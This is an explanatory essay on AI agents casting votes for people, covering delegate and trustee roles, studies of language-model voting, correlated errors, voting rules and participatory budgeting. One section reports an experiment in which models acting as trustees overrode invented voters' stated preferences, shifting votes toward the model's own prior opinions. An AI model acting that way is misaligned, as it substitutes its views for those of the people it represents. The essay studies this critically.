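The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates three questions that the old debate treats as one: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to the threat of punishment. Burke, who represented Bristol, thought that a member of parliament should use his own judgement to serve the whole nation, even against the interests of his constituents. An AI trustee would also use its own judgement, but would aim at the good of one person. It would have no election to lose, so its principal could hold it to account only by noticing what it had done.

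Hanna Pitkin's influential *The Concept of Representation* (1967) argues that a representative must act in the principal's interest but remain responsive to the principal's wishes, and that the two should not be in serious, persistent conflict. By that standard, an agent may sometimes depart from what its principal would have done if it can give reasons that the principal would accept. An agent that keeps overruling its principal does not represent them, whether or not its vote can bind them.

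### When a model judges what is good for a voter

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the delegate and trustee roles by having language models vote on behalf of 100 invented American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The models voted on ten contested proposals, on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and on five where experts largely agree, on subjects such as vaccination and free trade. Each proposal also had a version with the opposite meaning. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, all since superseded.

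As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it rated how good a yes and a no would each be for the voter on a scale from 0 to 100, and the option with the higher total won. One method used separate scores for the short and the long term. The other scored each of six five-year periods and multiplied each score by a power of a discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and with a factor of 1, all periods count equally.

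Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her party and business background. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. Whoever sets the weight on the long term therefore decides her trustee's vote. If the long term counts for a quarter of the total, no wins by about 69 to 59, and if it counts for three quarters, yes wins by about 66 to 56.

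Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view, without a voter's profile. This is the model prior, the opinion a language model tends to express when it knows little about its principal. On the contested proposals, the priors were mostly liberal, and trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted in line with them more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model prior | Trustee votes matching the model prior |
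|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Most trustees also moved towards the experts on questions where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the model's own views already matched the experts' on almost all of these questions, so the trustees were moving towards the model's views in both cases, which is an improvement only where the model is right.

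Switching from delegates to trustees changed the votes cast for Republicans most. On contested proposals, their delegates matched the model prior in 19% of votes and their trustees in almost 62%. For Democrats, agreement with the prior fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning less than $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. The switch would therefore move the overall result to the left, mainly by changing the votes cast for conservatives and people on lower incomes.

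Some of this may be good judgement rather than bias, since a poorer voter may well gain from a state pension. Margaret, another of the invented Republicans, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it gave a yes 85 and 90 points and a no 50 and 40, so yes wins however the short and long term are weighted. The model changed its vote because it was scoring her benefit and her belief in self-reliance no longer counted for much, not because it was considering the long term.

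GPT-4o mini, the smallest GPT model, was also an unreliable judge. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and also voted to keep them low in every case. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. The experiment shows how much the two roles differ, but not which would leave people better off.

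Choosing delegates doesn't remove the model's influence altogether. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) reports that digital twins meant to copy particular people often favoured humans over technology more than those people did. A delegate's bias is at least easier to detect, because one can compare its vote with the principal's own.

### When there is no settled view to copy

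Both standards are harder to apply when the principal has no firm opinion. If a resident is equally likely to choose the park or the pool, a perfect clone would toss a coin for her. A trustee would give a reason for its choice, but with so little information about what she wants, the reason would probably come from the model's prior.

Asking her may also create the opinion the agent is looking for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructivist theorists hold that representation itself shapes people's preferences. That makes her approval of the agent weaker evidence that it represents her. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) discusses the related danger that people may trust an agent too much because they helped build it. In that project, interviewers asked participants how well their agents represented them, but also planned to compare the agents' survey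 answers with the participants' own.

Inconsistent preferences cause a different problem. If someone prefers the park to the library, the library to the pool and the pool to the park, no set of payoffs can describe what she wants, because the park would have to be worth more than itself. A delegate can still copy her answer to each pair, even though the answers contradict each other. A trustee has to decide which of her preferences to overrule, and Pitkin's test suggests it should tell her which.

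Preferences that change are the hardest case, because the agent has to predict what its principal would think after hearing arguments she has not heard. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss an issue, offer a way to test such predictions.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the demographic profiles of 526 American voters from a 2019 poll, America in One Room, and the same briefing materials the voters had received. On questions about the opposing party, the voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50 points. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but their shift was five to seven times as large as the voters'. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed. When Wali and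 Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility among the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas fell by 0.75 points, so the models' answers could shift without any relevant argument.

More recent models did no better in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, using six models, including two versions of GPT-6. Support among the agents started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended between 31% and 49%. The results were similar when the agents could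 not see one another's arguments.

Reminding an agent of its position, by contrast, makes it less likely to change sides. In Jang and colleagues' other simulated debates, about half of the agents changed sides without a reminder, but far fewer did when a single line restated their starting position. This may help explain why agents in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. Neither the agents that changed sides nor those that held their position were weighing arguments as their principals would.

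In these two polls, agents erred less by sticking to their original views than by changing them too readily. DeepSeek's personas missed the Americans' average change by 0.23 points, while every other model missed it by at least 0.7. In the Korean poll, telling the agents which side their respondents had originally taken brought the final result closer to the real one, mostly because the agents stuck to that side. These averages may hide people who changed their minds in opposite directions. Still, the results suggest that an agent that hears a new argument should keep to the last view its principal confirmed until it can ask again.

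## What prediction errors do when the votes are counted

Suppose a town votes yes or no on building a library, and an agent casts each resident's ballot. Some agents will misjudge how their resident would vote. The town may still get the decision its residents want, because mistakes about supporters partly cancel mistakes about opponents. How much they cancel depends on whether the agents are equally accurate for both sides and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

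### When agents are equally accurate for both sides

Let p be the share of residents who support the library, and q the probability that an agent votes as its principal would. The recorded yes votes come from supporters whose agents are right and opponents whose agents are wrong:

Recorded support = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

Suppose 60% of voters support the library and agents predict votes with 77% accuracy, about what the best model achieved in the Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues. Expected recorded support is then 0.23 + 0.54 × 0.60, or about 55%. The library still wins, but its lead over the halfway mark shrinks from 10 points to 5.4. In general, errors multiply this lead by 2q − 1, where q is the agents' accuracy, so the expected majority favors the same side as long as accuracy is above 50%.

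A smaller lead can still change the result. If the town required a two-thirds majority, a library with 75% support would fail, because its expected share of the vote would be only 63.5%. Chance also matters more in a small town. With 100 residents, 60 of them supporters, the library would fail to get a majority about one time in eight, even if the agents' mistakes were independent. With 1,000 residents and the same level of support, this would almost never happen. If support were only 51%, even a town of 10,000 would get the wrong result about one time in ten.

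### When agents make more mistakes about one side

Now suppose agents vote correctly for a share a of supporters and a share b of opponents:

Recorded support = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

Suppose 52% of residents support the library, and agents are right about 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents. Recorded support is then 46.2%, made up of the 39% of residents who are correctly recorded as supporters and the 7.2% who are opponents recorded as supporters by mistake, so the library loses. These agents are right about almost 80% of residents overall, which makes them more accurate than the agents above that preserved the majority.

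Setting recorded support to one half shows how much true support the library needs:

Support needed = (b − ½) / (a + b − 1)

Here the library needs 58.3% support to win. If its support is below that, a larger electorate makes it more likely to lose, because chance is less likely to tip the result in its favor. Even with accuracies of 77.5% and 82.5%, a gap of five points, the library would need 54%. Park and colleagues found a gap of about this size between ideological groups even with their best-informed prompted agents, though a gap between groups matters only if the groups vote differently.

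The model prior, or the model's own opinion, could produce a much larger gap. Suppose agents know the views of 80% of residents and vote no for everyone else, because the model is biased against public spending. If 60% of residents support the library, only 48% of the recorded votes will be in favour. The library will lose, even though the agents vote correctly for 88% of residents.

If the town knew a and b, it could calculate the true result from the recorded one. But to learn them for a new proposal, it would have to ask a random sample of residents how they would vote, and that sample would already give an estimate of support. The correction would also change only the total, so residents whose agents had voted the wrong way would still have those votes recorded under their names.

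### When agents make the same mistake

Agents that favour neither side in the long run can still misread a particular proposal together. An ambiguous sentence in the ballot text, for example, might turn thousands of yes votes into no votes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always move the count in the same direction by the same amount. If each agent's error has variance σ², then for n agents:

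Variance of the average error = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent agents has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be equally reliable:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a million agents and a correlation r of only 0.01, m is about 100. Adding more agents hardly helps, since m cannot exceed 1/r.

In a city of a million where 60% support the library and the agents are 77% accurate, recorded support would be within a small fraction of a point of 55.4% if the agents' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.01, recorded support would typically be about four points higher or lower than that, and the library would lose roughly one time in ten. The city would then have no more protection against the agents' mistakes than a village of 100 whose agents made independent errors.

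Recent measurements suggest that using several different language models to make errors less alike has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

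A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

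In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that choosing models from different families also made little difference. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and also read judgements from the models' internal activity. With the main method of reading that activity, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families.

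In all four studies, the models answered the same questions, each with one right answer, whereas each voting agent predicts a different person from different information. Voting agents' errors could therefore be much less correlated, although even a correlation of 0.01 matters in a large electorate. The Korean simulation by Jang and colleagues is closer to a real vote. The choice of model there determined which side started with a majority, so a city that ran all its agents on one of those models could have got either result.

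### Virtual democracy

When there are more than two options, an agent may have to predict a voter's whole ranking. Researchers studied this problem, under the name virtual democracy, before today's language models existed. In a virtual democracy, a system learns a model of each voter's preferences from examples, then holds an election with the predicted preferences as votes whenever a decision comes up.

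*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied this to the question of whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between two possible accidents. Each option had 23 features, such as the number of people of various kinds and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much weight each voter gave to each feature. An option's score was the weighted sum of its features, plus random noise to allow for inconsistent answers.

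A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model and had the car choose the option with the highest score. They proved that plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules would select the same option when applied to the averaged model. Averaging makes the choice of rule seem unimportant because it has already removed much of the disagreement between voters. It also gives more influence to people who answered decisively, because the method assigns them larger weights.

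In simulations with 20 voters and five options, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine's visitors had made only about 14 comparisons each. On their data, the averaged model picked the same winner as the individual models in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas and 95.1% of ten-option ones. Averaging therefore changed few results, but the models' accuracy couldn't be checked because nobody knew what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen in the test dilemmas.

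### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors

If the models vote separately, the choice of voting rule matters again. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. Predictions are almost perfect when φ is near 0 and almost random when it is near 1.

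The Borda count is provably robust to prediction errors. If one option has a moderate lead over another in average Borda score, the probability that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules based on pairwise majorities provably lack this robustness. For any amount of noise, there are elections with clear pairwise majorities in which these rules will probably put two options in the wrong order.

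A small version of their counterexample shows why. Suppose 55 residents rank the options park, library, pool, and 45 rank them library, pool, park. If φ is 0.5, an agent correctly orders two neighbouring options in its principal's ranking two thirds of the time, and the first and last choices 76% of the time.

| Method | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Park against library | Park 55, library 45 | Library 53, park 47 |
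| Plurality | Park 55, library 45, pool 0 | Library 41, park 38, pool 21 |
| Borda count | Library 145, park 110, pool 45 | Library 119, park 104, pool 76 |

The park and the library are next to each other in the majority's ranking, so agents often swap them, and the park loses about 18 votes. They are at opposite ends of the minority's ranking, so agents swap them less often, and the park gains only about 11. The agents are less accurate about the park's supporters than about its opponents, as in the yes-or-no vote that went wrong. By the same formula, the park would need the support of 61% of residents to beat the library.

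The Borda count gives the same winner in both columns. Swapping two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking reverses that voter's vote in the pairwise contest between them, but moves each option by only one point on the Borda scale, which runs from 0 to 39 when there are 40 options. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals in the Borda ranking when φ was 0.3 or less. With more noise, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap between two options' scores widened.

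Robustness alone doesn't justify choosing a rule, however. In the table, the Borda count picks the library even when every prediction is perfect, although 55 of the 100 residents want the park most. The proof also assumes that agents' errors are independent and centred on each voter's true ranking. If every agent overrated libraries because of the same model prior, the Borda count would carry that error into the result.

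Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reach a more favorable conclusion about Copeland's method, a pairwise rule that elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests, but they ask a different question. They studied rankings that are noisy versions of how much voters value each option, and compared the winner's total value to voters with that of the best option. Copeland's method and the Borda count have the same upper limit on worst-case loss, however many options there are, while plurality's worst-case loss can grow much larger as options are added. Pairwise rules may therefore be acceptable if a town only wants a good outcome, but the Borda count has the stronger case if the town wants the outcome its residents would have voted for.

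### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Kahng and several of the same researchers helped build a virtual democracy for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to recommend recipients.

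Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. A machine-learning model estimated each person's priorities from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people completed every session and then compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

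Fourteen of the volunteers also answered 50 new questions as a test. The learned models matched 83% of their answers on average, and the written rules matched 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% across people. The least accurate model was for a volunteer whose written rules scored 80%, so asking people to check their models could prevent some bad mistakes.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The votes are weighted by role, as all but one participant thought they should be. On average, they gave 46% of the influence to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so, as Lee and colleagues explain, the three staff members had about 15 votes each out of 100. The people who ate the food had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient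 organisations represented their interests.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. But that comparison can't show whether the result matched what the participants would have decided together. In practice, the system shows a dispatcher the top 12 organisations and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and so can catch a bad prediction before it affects anybody.

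### Generative social choice

Virtual democracy needs a list of options to rank. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write the options as well. They aim to sum up a population's opinions in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people.

The method uses the model to predict how a particular person would rate a given statement (a discriminative query) and to write a new statement that a given number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible (a generative query). To represent 100 people with five statements, it first requests a statement that would suit 20 of them and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

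If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The condition covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of.

To prove this, suppose there were such a group. At the start of the first round in which the method set aside one of its members, the whole group was still available, so the model could have written the statement they all preferred. A perfect model would have chosen that statement or one that 20 people rated at least as highly. The member set aside in that round must therefore have received a statement they rated at or above the level in question, which contradicts the assumption.

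In August 2024, the researchers tested the method on abortion policy with GPT-4o. They asked 100 American residents to explain their views and rate how well each of five example statements captured them, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The model then produced five new statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

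A second sample of 100 residents rated the new statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Giving GPT-4o everyone's answers and asking for five statements worked almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The more elaborate method therefore adds only a little in practice, but it has a guarantee that a single request lacks.

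The high ratings come partly from giving people the statements that suited them best. The average across all ten statements, including the five from the simpler method, was only 2.74. The test also did not measure how well the model represented the people who had explained their views, because they never saw the statements it wrote from their answers.

The guarantee requires more accurate predictions than GPT-4o made. When the researchers hid one of a participant's ratings of the example statements, GPT-4o's prediction of it was off by 0.93 points on average. The model put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. The generative queries are harder to check because the researchers had to judge the new statements by ratings that the same model predicted.

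The proof shows how errors of this size could weaken the guarantee. Suppose every predicted rating were within one point of the truth and the model still found the statement with the best predicted ratings. It might underrate by one point the statement that the group preferred and overrate by one point the statement it chose. A group entitled to "excellently" could then end up with statements that they all rated only "well", two points lower. Some of GPT-4o's predictions were off by more than one point, so even this weaker guarantee would not hold.

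The researchers looked for violations among the statements they had. The largest group with a shared complaint about the new list had five members, far short of the 20 needed for a violation. The simpler method's list had a group of nine. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the final list alongside other participants' statements, and adopting the list only if none of those statements reveals a violation. Real votes would catch some of the model's mistakes, but participants would have to return to vote.

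### Linked questions

Even perfectly accurate agents can produce a decision that makes no sense when the questions are linked. Suppose a town can afford either a library or a pool from its current budget, and would raise the local tax if, and only if, it built both. Three residents' agents vote correctly on each question:

| Resident | Build the library? | Build the pool? | Raise the tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
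| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident has a consistent plan, but the town has voted for two buildings and against the tax needed to pay for them. The study of such cases, judgment aggregation, grew out of a similar problem in courts. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives an example with three judges. Two find that there was a contract and two find that the defendant would have breached it, but only one finds both and rules for the plaintiff. The other two rule against the plaintiff, even though a majority supports each finding the plaintiff needs to win.

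The town could vote only on the buildings and let the result determine the tax, but two of the three residents would oppose that tax. It could instead vote on complete packages, but each resident wants a different one, so the vote would be a three-way tie. The number of packages also grows quickly, with ten yes-or-no questions allowing up to 1,024 combinations. Reaching compatible decisions is particularly difficult for proposals such as Hidalgo's augmented democracy, which treat each bill separately. A party can at least check that the promises in its programme are compatible.

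Prediction errors also make contradictions more likely within a single ballot. An agent that is right 80% of the time on each of three questions, with independent errors, gets all three right only 51% of the time. Any single mistake on Ana's ballot would leave her with an inconsistent plan. Her agent could catch that by checking the ballot before casting it, but the same check would not have prevented the town's contradictory result, because all three residents' ballots were consistent.

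## Casting ballots for people who do not vote

A town could count the ballots of people who vote and use agents only for those who don't. Turnout in participatory budgeting is often tiny. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, cite rates of 1–3% in Chicago and, at the extreme, 0.1% in Germany.

In a large electorate, low turnout distorts the result mainly when the people who stay home would have voted differently from those who turn up. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a library, but only 20% of its supporters vote, compared with 40% of its opponents. The library then loses by 12 votes to 16. If agents vote for the 72 absent residents and predict both supporters' and opponents' votes with 77% accuracy, the library can expect about 54 of the 100 votes, enough to win. Agents would need only slightly more than 58% accuracy to restore the majority,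 although they could still get the result wrong if they made more mistakes about supporters than about opponents.

### Two ways to spend a budget

Most cities fund projects in order of their votes, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Researchers call this the greedy rule. The method of equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters, who can spend their shares only on projects they voted for. The website *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* explains that a project is affordable if its supporters together have enough money left to pay for it. The method funds the affordable project with the most votes, splits the cost as equally as possible among its supporters, and repeats this until nothing is affordable. Supporters who have run out of money no longer count towards a project's votes, and those who can pay only part of an equal share of the cost count as a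 fraction of a vote.

Suppose ten residents have 10,000 euros to spend. Six want a running track, and five of those six also want a skate park. The other four want only a reading room. The table shows what happens in two cases. In the first, three of those four do not vote. In the second, agents vote for those three, but one agent wrongly picks the track and the skate park.

| | Cost (euros) | Votes if everyone votes | Votes if three stay home | Votes with three agents, one mistaken |
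|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running track | 6,000 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Skate park | 4,000 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Reading room | 3,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Greedy winners** | | Track, skate park | Track, skate park | Track, skate park |
| **Equal shares winners** | | Track, reading room | Track, skate park | Track, reading room |

When everyone votes, each resident has 1,000 euros. The track uses up its six supporters' shares, so nobody can pay for the skate park, and the other four residents pay 750 euros each for the reading room. When three of those four stay home, the fourth can't afford the reading room alone. If agents vote for the three absent residents, two correct agents are enough for it to be funded again.

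The greedy rule gives the same result in all three cases, but four residents get nothing each time. A rule can therefore be very stable under low turnout without being fair.

Equal shares often leaves money unspent. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) found that the method used only 32% of the available funds on average when applied to whole Polish cities. A common remedy is to raise everyone's share a little at a time and rerun the method, as long as the winners still fit the real budget. This raised spending to 98%. In the example, the skate park wins because of this remedy when three residents stay home.

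Faliszewski and colleagues calculated that applying equal shares citywide in Warsaw would have cut the proportion of voters who got none of their chosen projects from 16% to 6%. However, the average voter would have seen 13% less money go to projects they supported.

### How well agents copied voters in Aarau and the United States

The Swiss town of Aarau used equal shares for its first participatory budget in 2023. It had 50,000 francs to spend and 33 projects to choose from, including public bicycle pumps and a water playground. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, 17 projects won, most of them cheap.

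*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested whether agents could reproduce these votes, the votes in a survey held beforehand and those of Americans in three presidential elections. The six language models tested were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded. They received a description of each voter and the options, but no examples of how anyone had voted. For Aarau, the description could include demographics, political interests, preferred types of project and what the voter wanted from the result. The study's 363 elections are different combinations of models, ballots, voter information and counting rules applied to only five sets of votes.

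The researchers measured consistency by checking, for every pair of options that a voter had ranked one above the other, whether the agent put them in the same order. If a voter gave a festival four points, a garden two and a disco none, the agent had three pairs to reproduce. With two presidential candidates there is only one pair, so consistency is the share of votes that the agents got right.

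| Vote | Options | Voters copied | Average individual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections, 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey with hypothetical projects | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Actual Aarau vote | 33 | 505 | 5.68% |

Part of this drop comes from the larger number of options, and the American profiles also included party and ideology, which make a presidential vote easy to predict. But the Aarau figure is poor even for a long ballot. Using the measure as the study describes it, an agent that picked three of the 33 projects at random would match about 8.5% of the pairs for a voter who supported three. The agents therefore seem to have had almost no ability to predict what individual residents would choose.

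The agents' choices also sometimes changed with the type of ballot. GPT-4o mini's choices were 74.3% consistent across ballot types, such as naming one favourite and distributing points, compared with 97.1% for people. The comparison favours people, because the researchers used the points people gave in the actual vote to derive their other types of ballot. Still, a town that gave its agents a different type of ballot might get different votes.

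### Why the winners matched better than the ballots

Combined, the agents' ballots picked many of the right winners. Majumdar and colleagues measured this collective consistency by comparing winners and losers in pairs, as they had done for ballots. It averaged 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

Some of the agents' mistakes will have cancelled out, but the measure also favours equal shares because that rule elects more projects. With 33 projects, a random list of 17 winners would match about 26% of the pairs in a real list of the same length, compared with about 17% for lists of seven. To correct for this, the researchers kept only the most popular equal-shares winners, as many as the greedy rule elected. Consistency under equal shares was still 22.8% higher than under the greedy rule.

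The correction accounts for the number of winners but not their cost. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so many of them will win regardless of who votes. Under the greedy rule, a few votes gained or lost by one expensive project can change whether several others win. Running equal shares on random ballots would show how much of the 69.9% comes from project costs and how much from what the agents knew about voters.

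A simple neural network did slightly better than the language models, by 1.7% on individual ballots and 2.9% on results. This is probably because it was trained on voters' traits and real ballots, which showed which projects were popular in Aarau, whereas the language models had to infer this without that data. During a vote, a town could train such a model on the ballots already cast, but it couldn't do so before the first ones came in.

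### Agents for likely abstainers

Majumdar and colleagues then tested whether agents could repair low turnout. They used 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys before and after the vote, and identified people likely to abstain because of low engagement, poor digital skills or low trust. They removed some of these people's ballots and replaced them with ballots from agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 in the main test. The measure of success was the share of lost consistency that the agents restored:

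Recovery = (consistency with agents − consistency without agents) / (1 − consistency without agents)

If absences reduce consistency to 80% and agents raise it to 90%, for example, recovery is one half.

When agents voted on behalf of up to 94 of the 126 people in the low-engagement group, recovery under equal shares was up to 50% higher than when agents voted on behalf of randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with poor digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Averaged over the three groups, recovery was 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy rule, or 6.7% higher with the same number of winners.

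These percentages are based on very few projects. For the low-engagement group, agents restored two missing winners under equal shares and removed two mistaken ones under the greedy rule. For each of the other groups, they corrected three projects under either rule. The results also varied by district, with agents for likely abstainers doing worse than agents for random voters in two of 17 districts under equal shares and in seven under the greedy rule.

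A more basic problem is that all these "abstainers" had voted. This let the researchers compare the agents' ballots with real ones, but someone who votes despite little interest in politics may want different things from someone who stays home. The researchers also judged trust partly from people's opinions of the result, which nobody could know when casting a ballot for them.

Changing the counting rule may help more than adding agents if absences are random. When Majumdar and colleagues removed a random 80% of voters, equal shares still elected about 83% of the original winners. In an experiment by Fairstein and colleagues, about 1,800 online participants voted on projects for an imaginary city. Counting only 25–50% of the ballots rarely changed the winners under equal shares, while the greedy rule was usually much less stable. In the Aarau survey, equal shares lost no consistency even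 when the likely abstainers did not vote, so agents had no lost consistency to restore.

### When the same group votes repeatedly

An agent can learn more about its principal if the same people vote regularly, as in a committee. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in this setting. Perpetual voting rules track who got their way in past decisions and give more influence to people who have been losing, so that a minority wins some of the time.

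Absences disrupt this bookkeeping. Under a rule called Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each decision. The voters who approved the winning option then lose a combined weight equal to the total number of voters, which keeps the average at 1. If the system treats an absent voter's ballot as empty, that voter gains weight without losing any. Someone who misses the first five decisions comes back with a weight of 6, six times the average, even if they would have been happy with all five results.

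Shah and colleagues gave each absent voter an artificial delegate, which learns only from that voter's own past ballots. They described each option by a list of features x, such as cost and feasibility, and assumed that a voter approves it when

w · x + ε > τ

where w lists how much the voter cares about each feature, ε is random noise and τ is the voter's threshold for approval. The delegate estimates w and τ from the options that the voter has approved and rejected, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no choices. It then approves any new option whose weighted score reaches the threshold. No language model is involved.

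The tests were simulations with 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority group, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Shah and colleagues used three measures of fairness:

- **Longest dry spell:** how long a voter goes without a decision they approve of.
- **Inequality of influence:** a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal influence. Voters who approve a winning option share the credit for it equally.
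- **Quota compliance:** whether voters get their way about as often as their support warrants. If the most popular option that a voter approves has 30% support in each of ten rounds, that voter should be satisfied with about three of the ten decisions.

Absences led to longer dry spells and more unequal influence under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule, Perpetual Quota. When delegates voted for absent voters, both measures were usually not significantly different from their levels at full turnout, but quota compliance fell slightly under both rules. Fairness stayed roughly stable until voters missed more than half the decisions, which left the delegates too few ballots to learn from.

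Ordinary approval voting sometimes became fairer when people were absent, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority did not vote. Delegates that restored the majority's votes would prevent those wins.

The simulation also made the delegates' task easier. Voters' preferences never changed and followed, with little noise, the same formula that the delegates used to predict them. Members of both groups were equally likely to be absent, whereas in a real committee the people who keep losing might stop coming. Shah and colleagues checked whether delegates changed the decisions, but they counted a decision as preserved if it matched the result with either full or partial turnout, so a delegate that never changed any result would get a perfect score.

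### Filling in missing votes without agents

Statisticians have long treated missing votes as missing data. Shah and colleagues describe several ways to fill in, or impute, these votes. Multiple imputation generates several plausible votes for each absent person from a statistical model, so that researchers can see how much the result varies. Matching assigns an abstainer the same choice as voters who share the relevant characteristics. Researchers have mostly used these methods to ask, after an election, whether higher turnout would have changed the result.

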